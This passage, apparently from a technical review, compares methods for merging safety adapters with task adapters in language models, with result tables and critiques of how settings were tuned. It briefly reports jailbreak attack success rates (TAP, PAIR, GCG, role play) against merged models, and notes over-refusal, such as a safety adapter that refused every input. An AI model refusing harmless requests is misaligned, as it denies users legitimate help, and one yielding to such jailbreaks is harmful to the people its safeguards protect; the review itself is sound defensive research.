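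| 0.5 | 8.7 | 77.2 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 76.2 |

Ham and colleagues argue for soft removal and chose 0.1, but the results differ little between 0.1 and 1. In their main experiment, GSM8K accuracy had a spread of 1.3 points across random seeds. Almost all of the change happens between 0 and 0.1, which is odd. An adapter of rank 32 in a matrix with 4,096 rows would overlap with an unrelated one by 0.8% of its squared length. Removing a tenth of that overlap would alter the safety adapter by less than 1% of its length, which should not be enough to nearly double the rate of harmful answers.

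The adapters may overlap far more than they would by chance. Or the merge at $\alpha = 0$ may have skipped the halving in step 3, since Ham and colleagues describe it as adding the safety adapter directly. In that case the first row has twice as much of the safety adapter as the others, and the jump has little to do with projection.

The merge step also depends on a clean task adapter. Ham and colleagues train theirs with a method that keeps harmful behaviour out of it. With an adapter from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, switching from the unprojected merge to the QR-based one raised GSM8K accuracy from 68.9% to 75.5%, but also raised harmful answers from 3.8% to 8.5%. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the same switch raised harmful answers from 9.6% to 21.8% and lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 56.6%. Ham and colleagues explain that the rule protects everything in the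 task adapter, including harmful behaviour it has picked up, which accounts for the increase in harmful answers but not the drop in accuracy.

They also tried the opposite edit, projecting the task adapter onto the safety adapter's directions in the manner of Safe LoRA. This in effect deleted the task adapter, leaving only about 0.001% of its energy along its original direction. The model gave harmful answers to 18.0% of prompts and scored 63.3% on GSM8K, almost the same as the untouched chat model (19.2% and 62.8%).

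### Making singular directions perpendicular

Task Singular Vectors (TSV), the general merging rule from the earlier comparisons, does not treat safety specially, but EnchTable's interference score comes from it. In each layer, TSV replaces the modules' strongest singular directions with perpendicular ones and rebuilds the merged weight change from those.

Suppose the safety module writes to the output direction $(1, 0)$ and the task module to $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their cosine is 0.6. The closest perpendicular pair is about $(0.95, -0.32)$ and $(0.32, 0.95)$. Using this pair removes the overlap but slightly changes each module's direction, which now has a cosine of 0.95 with the one it learned. Wu and colleagues warn that these errors can be large when there are only a few modules. If two modules each contribute half of a layer's directions, together they fill the whole space and leave no unused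 directions.

They compared TSV with TIES, EnchTable and RESTA. RESTA is an earlier method that trains a harmful module and subtracts it from the model without further editing. Each cell gives the share of unsafe replies, then the task score, both in per cent.

| Expert | Before | RESTA | TIES | TSV | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, code | 80.2 / 67.4 | 2.0 / 61.6 | 88.2 / 62.8 | 1.4 / 61.9 | 2.9 / 63.2 |
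| Llama-3, mathematics | 47.1 / 59.7 | 4.2 / 44.3 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 0.1 / 45.0 | 0.9 / 57.8 |
| Llama-3, medicine | 8.3 / 73.7 | 23.3 / 61.7 | 54.7 / 71.1 | 23.9 / 62.7 | 0.3 / 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 32.4 / 68.3 | 5.6 / 66.2 | 55.0 / 0.0 | 76.2 / 0.0 | 5.4 / 72.6 |
| Mistral, code | 64.8 / 40.6 | 64.5 / 40.6 | 9.4 / 33.3 | 25.6 / 41.5 | 15.0 / 43.6 |

On the Llama experts, TSV did about as well as plain subtraction. On Qwen, TSV and TIES eliminated the coding skill, while plain subtraction lowered it by only about two points. EnchTable is the only rule in the table that worked on all five experts. RESTA's results on Mistral hardly differ from those of the unmerged expert, though, which suggests that the safety vector was too short. Rescaling it might have closed much of the gap.

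The Qwen results also show that a safety score means little once a model is broken. Wu and colleagues found that the TSV and TIES models could no longer hold a basic conversation, yet their judge labelled more than half of the replies unsafe. Ma, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found broken models that looked very safe.

### When the simpler rule does better

Merging rules that look for conflict between modules can remove more than plain averaging does. Zhou and Rodolà found in 2026 that TIES discarded much of an adapter's behaviour that linear merging kept. Djuhera and colleagues saw something similar with a safety module when they replaced the linear merge in SafeMERGE's flagged layers with TIES. On Qwen2.5, GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.4% to 56.7%, which erased most of the task module's gain over the original chat model's 54.6%. Harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of plainly worded harmful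 requests, rose from 10.1% to 15.5%, which erased all of the safety module's improvement on the chat model's 14.2%.

Trimming or a small coefficient seems a more likely cause than sign conflict. Although TIES was sometimes worse than the linear merge, on Llama-2 with GSM8K it was safer and lost only half a point of accuracy. DARE gave about the same results as linear merging throughout.

Ham and colleagues' comparison shows how much the coefficients matter. With their adapters, task arithmetic gave 12.4% harmful answers and 70.9% accuracy on GSM8K, while their own unprojected merge gave 4.7% and 74.0%. Both rules simply add the two adapters, so the coefficients presumably explain the difference. The 7.7-point gap in harmful answers is far larger than the 0.5-point gap between TIES (7.9%) and the QR-based merge (8.4%), although the QR-based merge was 2.7 points better at mathematics.

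Safe LoRA has the most erratic results. It reduced harmful answers on DirectHarm for all eight combinations of model and task that Djuhera and colleagues tested. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it cut a mathematics expert's score from 59.7% to 3.0% and made the expert less safe. In the same study, it worked much better on a coding adapter trained with LoRA on a chat model, the kind of module it was designed for. Unsafe replies fell from 27.3% to 2.7%, compared with 5.1% for EnchTable, with little loss of skill. The mathematics expert was a fully fine-tuned pretrained model, so its weight change contained everything it had learned since pretraining, and replacing parts of that change did far more damage.

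Each of the five papers concludes that its own rule best balances safety and skill. They can't all be right in general, and a rule that fails badly in another paper may have failed only because it was tested with the wrong threshold or coefficient.

### Data, tuning and attacks

The rules differ in what a developer needs in order to use them, and in how well their authors separated tuning from testing.

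| Rule | Data needed | How the authors chose the settings | Tests beyond fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | None, but needs pretrained and chat weights | In Ham and colleagues' comparison, by harmful answers and task accuracy | None in these comparisons |
| SafeMERGE | 100 to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers | Swept on GSM8K and DirectHarm, which are also test sets | None |
| LED-Merging | Example questions and answers for every behaviour | Grid search, with sweeps scored on HarmBench and GSM8K | None |
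| EnchTable | Harmful questions and answers, once per model family | One default for all experts, with a sweep on code | Ten jailbreak methods |
| CSULoRA | None, but needs pretrained and chat weights | Fixed constants | None |
| QR-based merge | None for the merge; harmful and harmless prompts for the safety adapter | By harmful answers and GSM8K accuracy | Backdoor triggers and three jailbreak methods |

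Choosing settings on the test prompts makes a rule look better than it would on new prompts. SafeMERGE's HEx-PHI results are therefore more informative than its DirectHarm results, although Djuhera and colleagues also looked at HEx-PHI when they compared safety adapters. CSULoRA has the least room for this kind of tuning but the weakest measure of safety. EnchTable's default setting carried over from Llama to Qwen and Mistral, which is good evidence that developers would not have to search for a new one each time.

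EnchTable kept unsafe replies below 10% against jailbreaks that used slang, misspellings or role play. But when attackers misrepresented who was asking or why, its coding and mathematics models gave unsafe replies 25% to 45% of the time, compared with about 60% for the ordinary chat model.

With Ham and colleagues' full method, including its special training, the model gave harmful answers to about 8% of fixed prompts. The rate rose to 20% under TAP and 27% under PAIR, two attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

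The main comparisons in all five papers leave out over-refusal. Ham and colleagues' safety adapter refused every input until they added harmless prompts with helpful answers to its training data. A merged model could also get part of its low harmful score by over-refusing.

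## Training modules so that they merge with less interference

Safe LoRA, EnchTable and similar rules repair modules after training. A developer who controls the training can instead produce a module that is easier to merge. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much information one training run needs about the other. Some need none, while others need a sample of the other module's inputs or both objectives in the same run.

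### Training without a known partner

The simplest method is to stop fine-tuning early, which keeps the task vector short and the merge closer to a step of joint training. Image models trained for one epoch merged about as well as fully trained ones, but a safety module may learn too little in that time. For example, Choudhary and colleagues' refusal module refused fewer jailbreak prompts when it had less training data.

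The best stopping point therefore depends on how much of the behaviour survives a merge, which the module's score before merging does not measure. A developer without a partner module could estimate this by adding random updates of a realistic length to each checkpoint and testing the behaviour again. This would be a rough but usable test, since Zhou and Rodolà found that even a random adapter weakens the module it is merged with.

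Another option is to train only the attention layers and leave the feed-forward layers at their base values. If both modules are trained this way, merging them cannot change the feed-forward layers. Researchers proposed this method for image models, where it improved weight disentanglement and the accuracy of the merged model.

Safety training can damage other skills even when it changes only the attention layers. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, trained LoRA adapters on just the query matrices in those layers. Training on jailbreak data lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.4% to 20.8%. The model often skipped the working and gave a wrong answer, or refused a harmless problem.

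CoTo, a progressive training method for LoRA, randomly switches each layer's adapter on or off during training. The probability that an adapter is on starts low and rises until all adapters are always on. With ten adapted layers and a probability of one half, all ten are on in only about one step in a thousand, so early training favours solutions that work with some adapters missing. The finished module should therefore work better when a few layers are damaged. In the reported experiments, CoTo improved both merging and resistance to pruning. This fits Zhou and Rodolà's finding that more redundant behaviours survive a merge better, although a refusal module would need to be tested separately.

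### Correcting a finished module

DisTaC, the method of Yoshida and colleagues, prepares a module after training but before the merge. It corrects the two faults they had identified, a task vector that is much longer than the others and predictions with low confidence. The steps are:

1. Multiply the task vector by a factor $\kappa$ to give it the chosen length.
2. Use the original fine-tuned model as a teacher and the rescaled model as a student.
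3. Train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on unlabelled inputs from the module's own task, with a penalty for moving far from the rescaled weights.

To raise confidence, the third step divides the student's raw output scores $z$ by a higher temperature than the teacher's before turning them into probabilities. A perfect match then requires, up to a constant,

$$z_{\text{student}} = \frac{T_{\text{student}}}{T_{\text{teacher}}}\; z_{\text{teacher}} .$$

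Suppose there are two possible answers, the teacher scores the right one 2 points higher, and the student's temperature is twice the teacher's. The student learns a lead of 4 points, which raises confidence in the right answer from 88% to 98%. A disturbance that reduced the lead by 3 points would change the teacher's answer but not the student's.

When one of eight image modules was too long, DisTaC raised the merged accuracy of TIES from 59.1% to 73.1%, close to the 74.0% for ordinary modules. When all eight had low confidence, it raised task arithmetic from 51.0% to 63.6% and TIES from 54.5% to 68.7%, but both merging rules still did worse than with ordinary modules. TSV's merged accuracy recovered fully, rising from 68% to 92% of the separate models' accuracy.

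Yoshida and colleagues found that shrinking the longer vector to equalise lengths works better than stretching the shorter one. This may be because, as in the earlier quadratic example, the damage a module does to another module grows with the square of its vector's length, so stretching the shorter vector would make its module more harmful to the others.

For the refusal and harm-grading modules, a developer could shrink the refusal module's task vector to about a quarter of its length and distil the module on harmful prompts, without needing written refusals. Choudhary and colleagues left a similar rescaling experiment undone. The other team would need to share only the length of its own task vector. Raising the confidence of refusals is riskier, because a module that already refuses some harmless requests would refuse them more firmly. Yoshida and colleagues advise calibrating the merged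 model afterwards, which corrects its stated confidence but would not by itself change its preferred answer.

### Keeping an adapter away from the other task's inputs

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, use a sample of the other task's inputs before training starts. Their method, OSRM, rests on a short calculation. Let $h_s$ be the input that a layer receives when the model reads a harmful prompt. After full-strength addition of a safety adapter and a task adapter, the layer computes

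$$W_{\text{merge}}\,h_s = (W_0 + B_sA_s)\,h_s + B_tA_t\,h_s .$$

The first term is the output with the safety adapter alone, and the second is the unwanted shift from the task adapter. If the rows of $H_s$ hold the inputs from $k$ harmful prompts, the total shift obeys

$$\|B_tA_tH_s^\top\|_F \le \|B_t\|_2\,\|A_tH_s^\top\|_F .$$

A task adapter therefore does little harm if $A_t$ barely responds to the safety inputs, whatever output directions $B_t$ learns. The cosine between the two adapters does not appear in the bound. OSRM chooses the starting value of $A_t$ by solving

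$$\min_A \|AH_s^\top\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad AA^\top = I .$$

The constraint rules out the useless solution $A = 0$. The objective to minimise is $(k-1)$ times the trace of $ASA^\top$, where $S = H_s^\top H_s/(k-1)$. For an adapter of rank $r$, the best rows of $A$ are the $r$ eigenvectors of $S$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions that safety inputs use least.

If a layer has three inputs and $S$ is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 0.01, a rank-1 adapter should read only the third input. Its average squared response to safety inputs is then about 0.01, compared with 1.67 for a random direction. However, an adapter that reads only the third input cannot learn a task that depends on the first.

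Zhang and Zhou found that freezing $A_t$ at the solution significantly reduced accuracy on the adapter's own task, so they use the solution only as a starting point and let training change it. They measured changes of up to about 14%, which they call marginal. In the example, a change of that size towards the first input gives $A = (0.14, 0, 0.99)$ and raises the response from 0.01 to 0.09, which is still far below the random level but nine times the intended response.

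To save memory and protect private data, the full algorithm also replaces each task's inputs with their average, which weakens the method further. With one partner module, this leaves a single vector per layer. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, any direction in the 1,023-dimensional space perpendicular to that vector solves the problem perfectly. The adapter then doesn't respond to the average harmful prompt, but it may respond strongly to the ways in which harmful prompts differ.

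OSRM improved the merged models when Zhang and Zhou trained RoBERTa-large, a text model, on eight language-understanding tasks. Before merging, the separate models averaged 88.1% with ordinary LoRA and 87.9% with OSRM. Merging them by task arithmetic gave 70.0% with ordinary LoRA and 76.6% with OSRM, and merging them by TIES gave 61.3% with ordinary LoRA and 66.7% with OSRM.

The averages hide losses on some tasks, which would matter if safety were one of them. With RegMean, a rule that fits the merged weights to each layer's outputs, accuracy on the question-answering test QNLI fell from 87.4% to 72.0%, although the average rose two points. On T5-large, task arithmetic gained 23 points on QNLI but lost 16 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

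The calculation also treats each layer separately, but in the merged model both adapters change the earlier layers, so the inputs to a later layer differ from those in the sample. And harmful requests can closely resemble legitimate ones. A medical adapter that has little effect when the model is asked about lethal doses may also fail to help when a nurse asks about safe ones.

### Gradient surgery during fine-tuning

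A developer with both datasets can compute a safety gradient at every step of task training. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use it to protect a chat model when the user's fine-tuning data contains harmful examples. If the task gradient $g_t$ and the safety gradient $g_s$ conflict, they apply the PCGrad projection to the task gradient only. The result, $g_t'$, goes into the update

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_t' + \rho\,g_s ,$$

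where $\rho$ is the weight on safety.

The safety loss is a KL loss that compares the model's output probabilities on harmful prompts with those of the original chat model. It preserves the original model's whole distribution of possible replies, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals teaches only the refusal text.

The conflict between the gradients came from the harmful data. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 with clean task data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Gradient surgery would therefore change little in a mathematics module trained on clean data, even though such a module can still weaken the merged model's refusals.

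The table gives results for Gemma-3-4B after training on sentiment classification with 20% harmful data.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 54.1 | 94.4 |
| 100 safety examples mixed in | 32.7 | 93.8 |
| SafeGrad with written refusals | 11.7 | 93.7 |
| SafeGrad with the KL loss | 4.4 | 93.5 |

SafeGrad protects the model well, but the table does not show that the projection is responsible. The mixed dataset has 100 safety examples and 1,000 user examples, so safety gets about a tenth of the task's weight, while SafeGrad weights the two losses equally by default. A fair test would keep the equal weighting and the KL loss and remove only the projection.

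The projection can itself be written as a change of weight. When the gradients conflict, substituting $g_t'$ into the final update gives

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_t + \left(\rho + \frac{|g_t\cdot g_s|}{\|g_s\|^2}\right) g_s .$$

For the earlier gradients $g_s = (1,0)$ and $g_t = (-3,3)$, with $\rho = 1$, surgery gives $(1,3)$. A weighted sum with a safety weight of 4 gives the same step. SafeGrad therefore differs from fixed task weights only because it adjusts the safety weight from step to step.

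When the two gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.05, surgery raises the weight from 1 to just 1.05. The increase may be much larger early in training, because the KL loss starts at its minimum, where its gradient is close to zero. Yi and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, but always used surgery. Harmful answers fell only from 4.4% to 3.4% over that range, so the precise weight seems to matter little. Tuned fixed weights often match specialized optimizers, so a plain weighted sum might do nearly as well here.

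Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested removing the projection in *NeuronGuard*, a method that trains a model to refuse even when its most safety-relevant neurons are switched off. When the task and safety gradients conflict, the full method picks one at random and projects it. Without projection, sentiment accuracy on a Llama model fell from 92% to 59%, not far above chance for two labels. This is weaker evidence for projection than the size of the drop suggests, because they tried the unprojected sum only with equal weights, and the three separate losses in the safety objective could easily dominate the task.

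Another result is hard to explain by conflict between gradients. Projecting both gradients at every step, as PCGrad does, gave 66% accuracy, while projecting only one, chosen at random, gave 92%. Averaged over the random choice, projecting one gradient produces an update exactly halfway between the plain sum and full PCGrad. If removing conflict were what mattered, we would expect its accuracy to fall between the plain sum's 59% and PCGrad's 66%. The training may be unstable enough that its step size or weighting needs attention first.

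### Projecting the safety gradient

SafeGrad protects safety from task training. OGPSA, the method of *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protects existing skills from safety training. It computes gradients on small sets of general questions and turns them into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$. At each safety step it uses

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - UU^\top g_s .$$

To first order, a small step along $\tilde g_s$ leaves the losses on those general questions unchanged. Among all directions with this property, $\tilde g_s$ lowers the safety loss fastest. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA removes the overlap even when the gradients have a positive dot product. For example, if the general gradient is $(0,1)$ and the safety gradient is $(3,2)$, an ordinary step would improve both safety and general skill, but OGPSA reduces the safety gradient to $(3,0)$ and loses the improvement in general skill.

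The main version uses two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each derived from 200 examples. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on refusals and then preference training. A higher jailbreak score means safer replies, the WildChat score is the share of toxic requests refused, and SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Jailbreak score | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
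|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Averaged with chat model | 73.4 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 60.4 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

OGPSA restored nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions (IFEval) with almost no loss of safety, outperforming both averaging and mixing. The trade-off was worse on Llama-3.1-8B, where the IFEval score rose from 43.3% to 57.7% but refusals on WildChat fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

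The headline figure, the mean percentage change from the chat model over ten benchmarks, is less persuasive. OGPSA raises it from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen, but recalculating it shows that SimpleQA alone supplies about 7.5 of those 8.8 points. OGPSA raises the SimpleQA score from 0.5% to 3.0% correct, which is a large change relative to the chat model's 3.3%. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes more than the entire increase.

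The low SimpleQA scores may partly reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. When the researchers built the protected direction from mathematics problems alone, the SimpleQA score still recovered to 3.4% after refusal fine-tuning, even though those problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. Measuring over-refusal would help settle this, but the evaluation doesn't do so because it uses only the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

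The subspace also goes out of date. In preference training, refreshing it every five steps gave 3.4% on SimpleQA and a jailbreak score of 72.6, compared with 1.5% and 65.1 for keeping the initial subspace. The subspace cannot be refreshed this way when merging with a separately trained task module.

The mixing baseline uses 10,000 safety examples and 10,000 general ones, with no search over other ratios. Its low jailbreak score suggests that this ratio gave safety too little weight. OGPSA clearly beat that mixture, but testing a range of fixed weights could have produced a better mixture.

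### Choosing attention heads

Cai and colleagues decide where to train instead of changing the direction of each step. For every attention head $h$, they compute the safety gradient $g_s$ and the gradient $g_u$ on general-knowledge questions. They then switch the head off and record how much general accuracy and refusal change. The conflict score is

$$C(h) = \frac{1-\cos(g_s,g_u)}{2}\;\exp\!\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}-\tilde H_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

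where $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$ are the head's percentile ranks for those two effects, from 0 to 1. With perpendicular gradients, a head that matters greatly for knowledge and hardly at all for refusal scores about 1.36. The reverse case scores 0.18. CAST, their method, trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores.

Each cell in the table gives average general skill, then average safety, both in per cent.

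| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the lowest-conflict heads preserves general skill best on all three models, but most of the benefit comes from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter of the heads avoids 72% of the loss of general skill on Llama, 76% on Qwen and 51% on Mistral. Choosing the quarter by conflict score raises these shares to 84%, 87% and 69%.

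The score also depends on the skill used to compute it. When Cai and colleagues replaced general-knowledge questions with mathematics problems, the lowest-scoring quarter of heads was no longer the best. On Llama, it reached 63.4% on GSM8K, while the next quarter up reached 83.4%. They suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, so the score underestimates heads that matter for mathematics. This could mislead a developer who plans to merge with a mathematics module.

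They also combined CAST with PCGrad, which raised Llama's general skill to 64.8% at a safety score of 89.7%. PCGrad uses gradients from general questions, while the plain runs train only on safety data with harmless requests mixed in. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a fixed mixture of safety data and those general questions, so some of PCGrad's advantage may come from the extra data.

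Training a safety module and a task module on different heads could be useful for merging, since the two would never change the same weight. The modules could still interfere, as the perpendicular modules did in the two-weight example.

### A comparison with several fixed weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, include the baseline that the other papers lack. They trained models on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, using five weightings of the two losses. Their method, RACO, builds on CAGrad, which corrects each update towards the objective that would improve least. In noisy language model training, this correction can favour the objective the developer cares less about. RACO therefore caps each gradient's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave that objective.

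In plots of helpfulness against harmlessness, RACO generally achieved a better trade-off than the fixed weights. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless but much more helpful. This is evidence that changing the gradient can help.

RACO's results were less consistent in a separate comparison, where GPT-5.1 judged pairs of answers with harmlessness as the priority. The baselines were fixed weights and another method that combines the losses. For the Gemma-3 chat model, RACO won less than half of the comparisons against each baseline at two of the three weightings. For the Qwen3 chat model, it won more than half against each at all three. Fixed weights are therefore a strong baseline in safety training too, and a paper needs to include them to show how much its projection adds.

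### The loss of independence

Methods that use more information about the other module also make the two modules harder to develop separately. Early stopping and CoTo need no information about the other module, and DisTaC can prepare a finished module with data from that module's own task. OSRM, however, needs the other module's inputs before training starts. If a developer adds a third module later, it can be trained to have little effect on the inputs of the first two, but the first two were not trained to have little effect on its inputs.

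The gradient methods use the other objective throughout training, so a team fine-tuning a medical model would need harmful prompts, and a team training refusals would need medical data. If either dataset changes, the team has to retrain the module. CAST's diagnosis takes about a minute per attention head on one GPU, or roughly 17 hours for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and a new task may need a new diagnosis.

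Extra computation is a smaller obstacle. In one comparison, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, plain safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, and training with the general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning. But a developer with both datasets and enough compute for these methods could also avoid merging by training one model on both, with well-chosen weights for each dataset.
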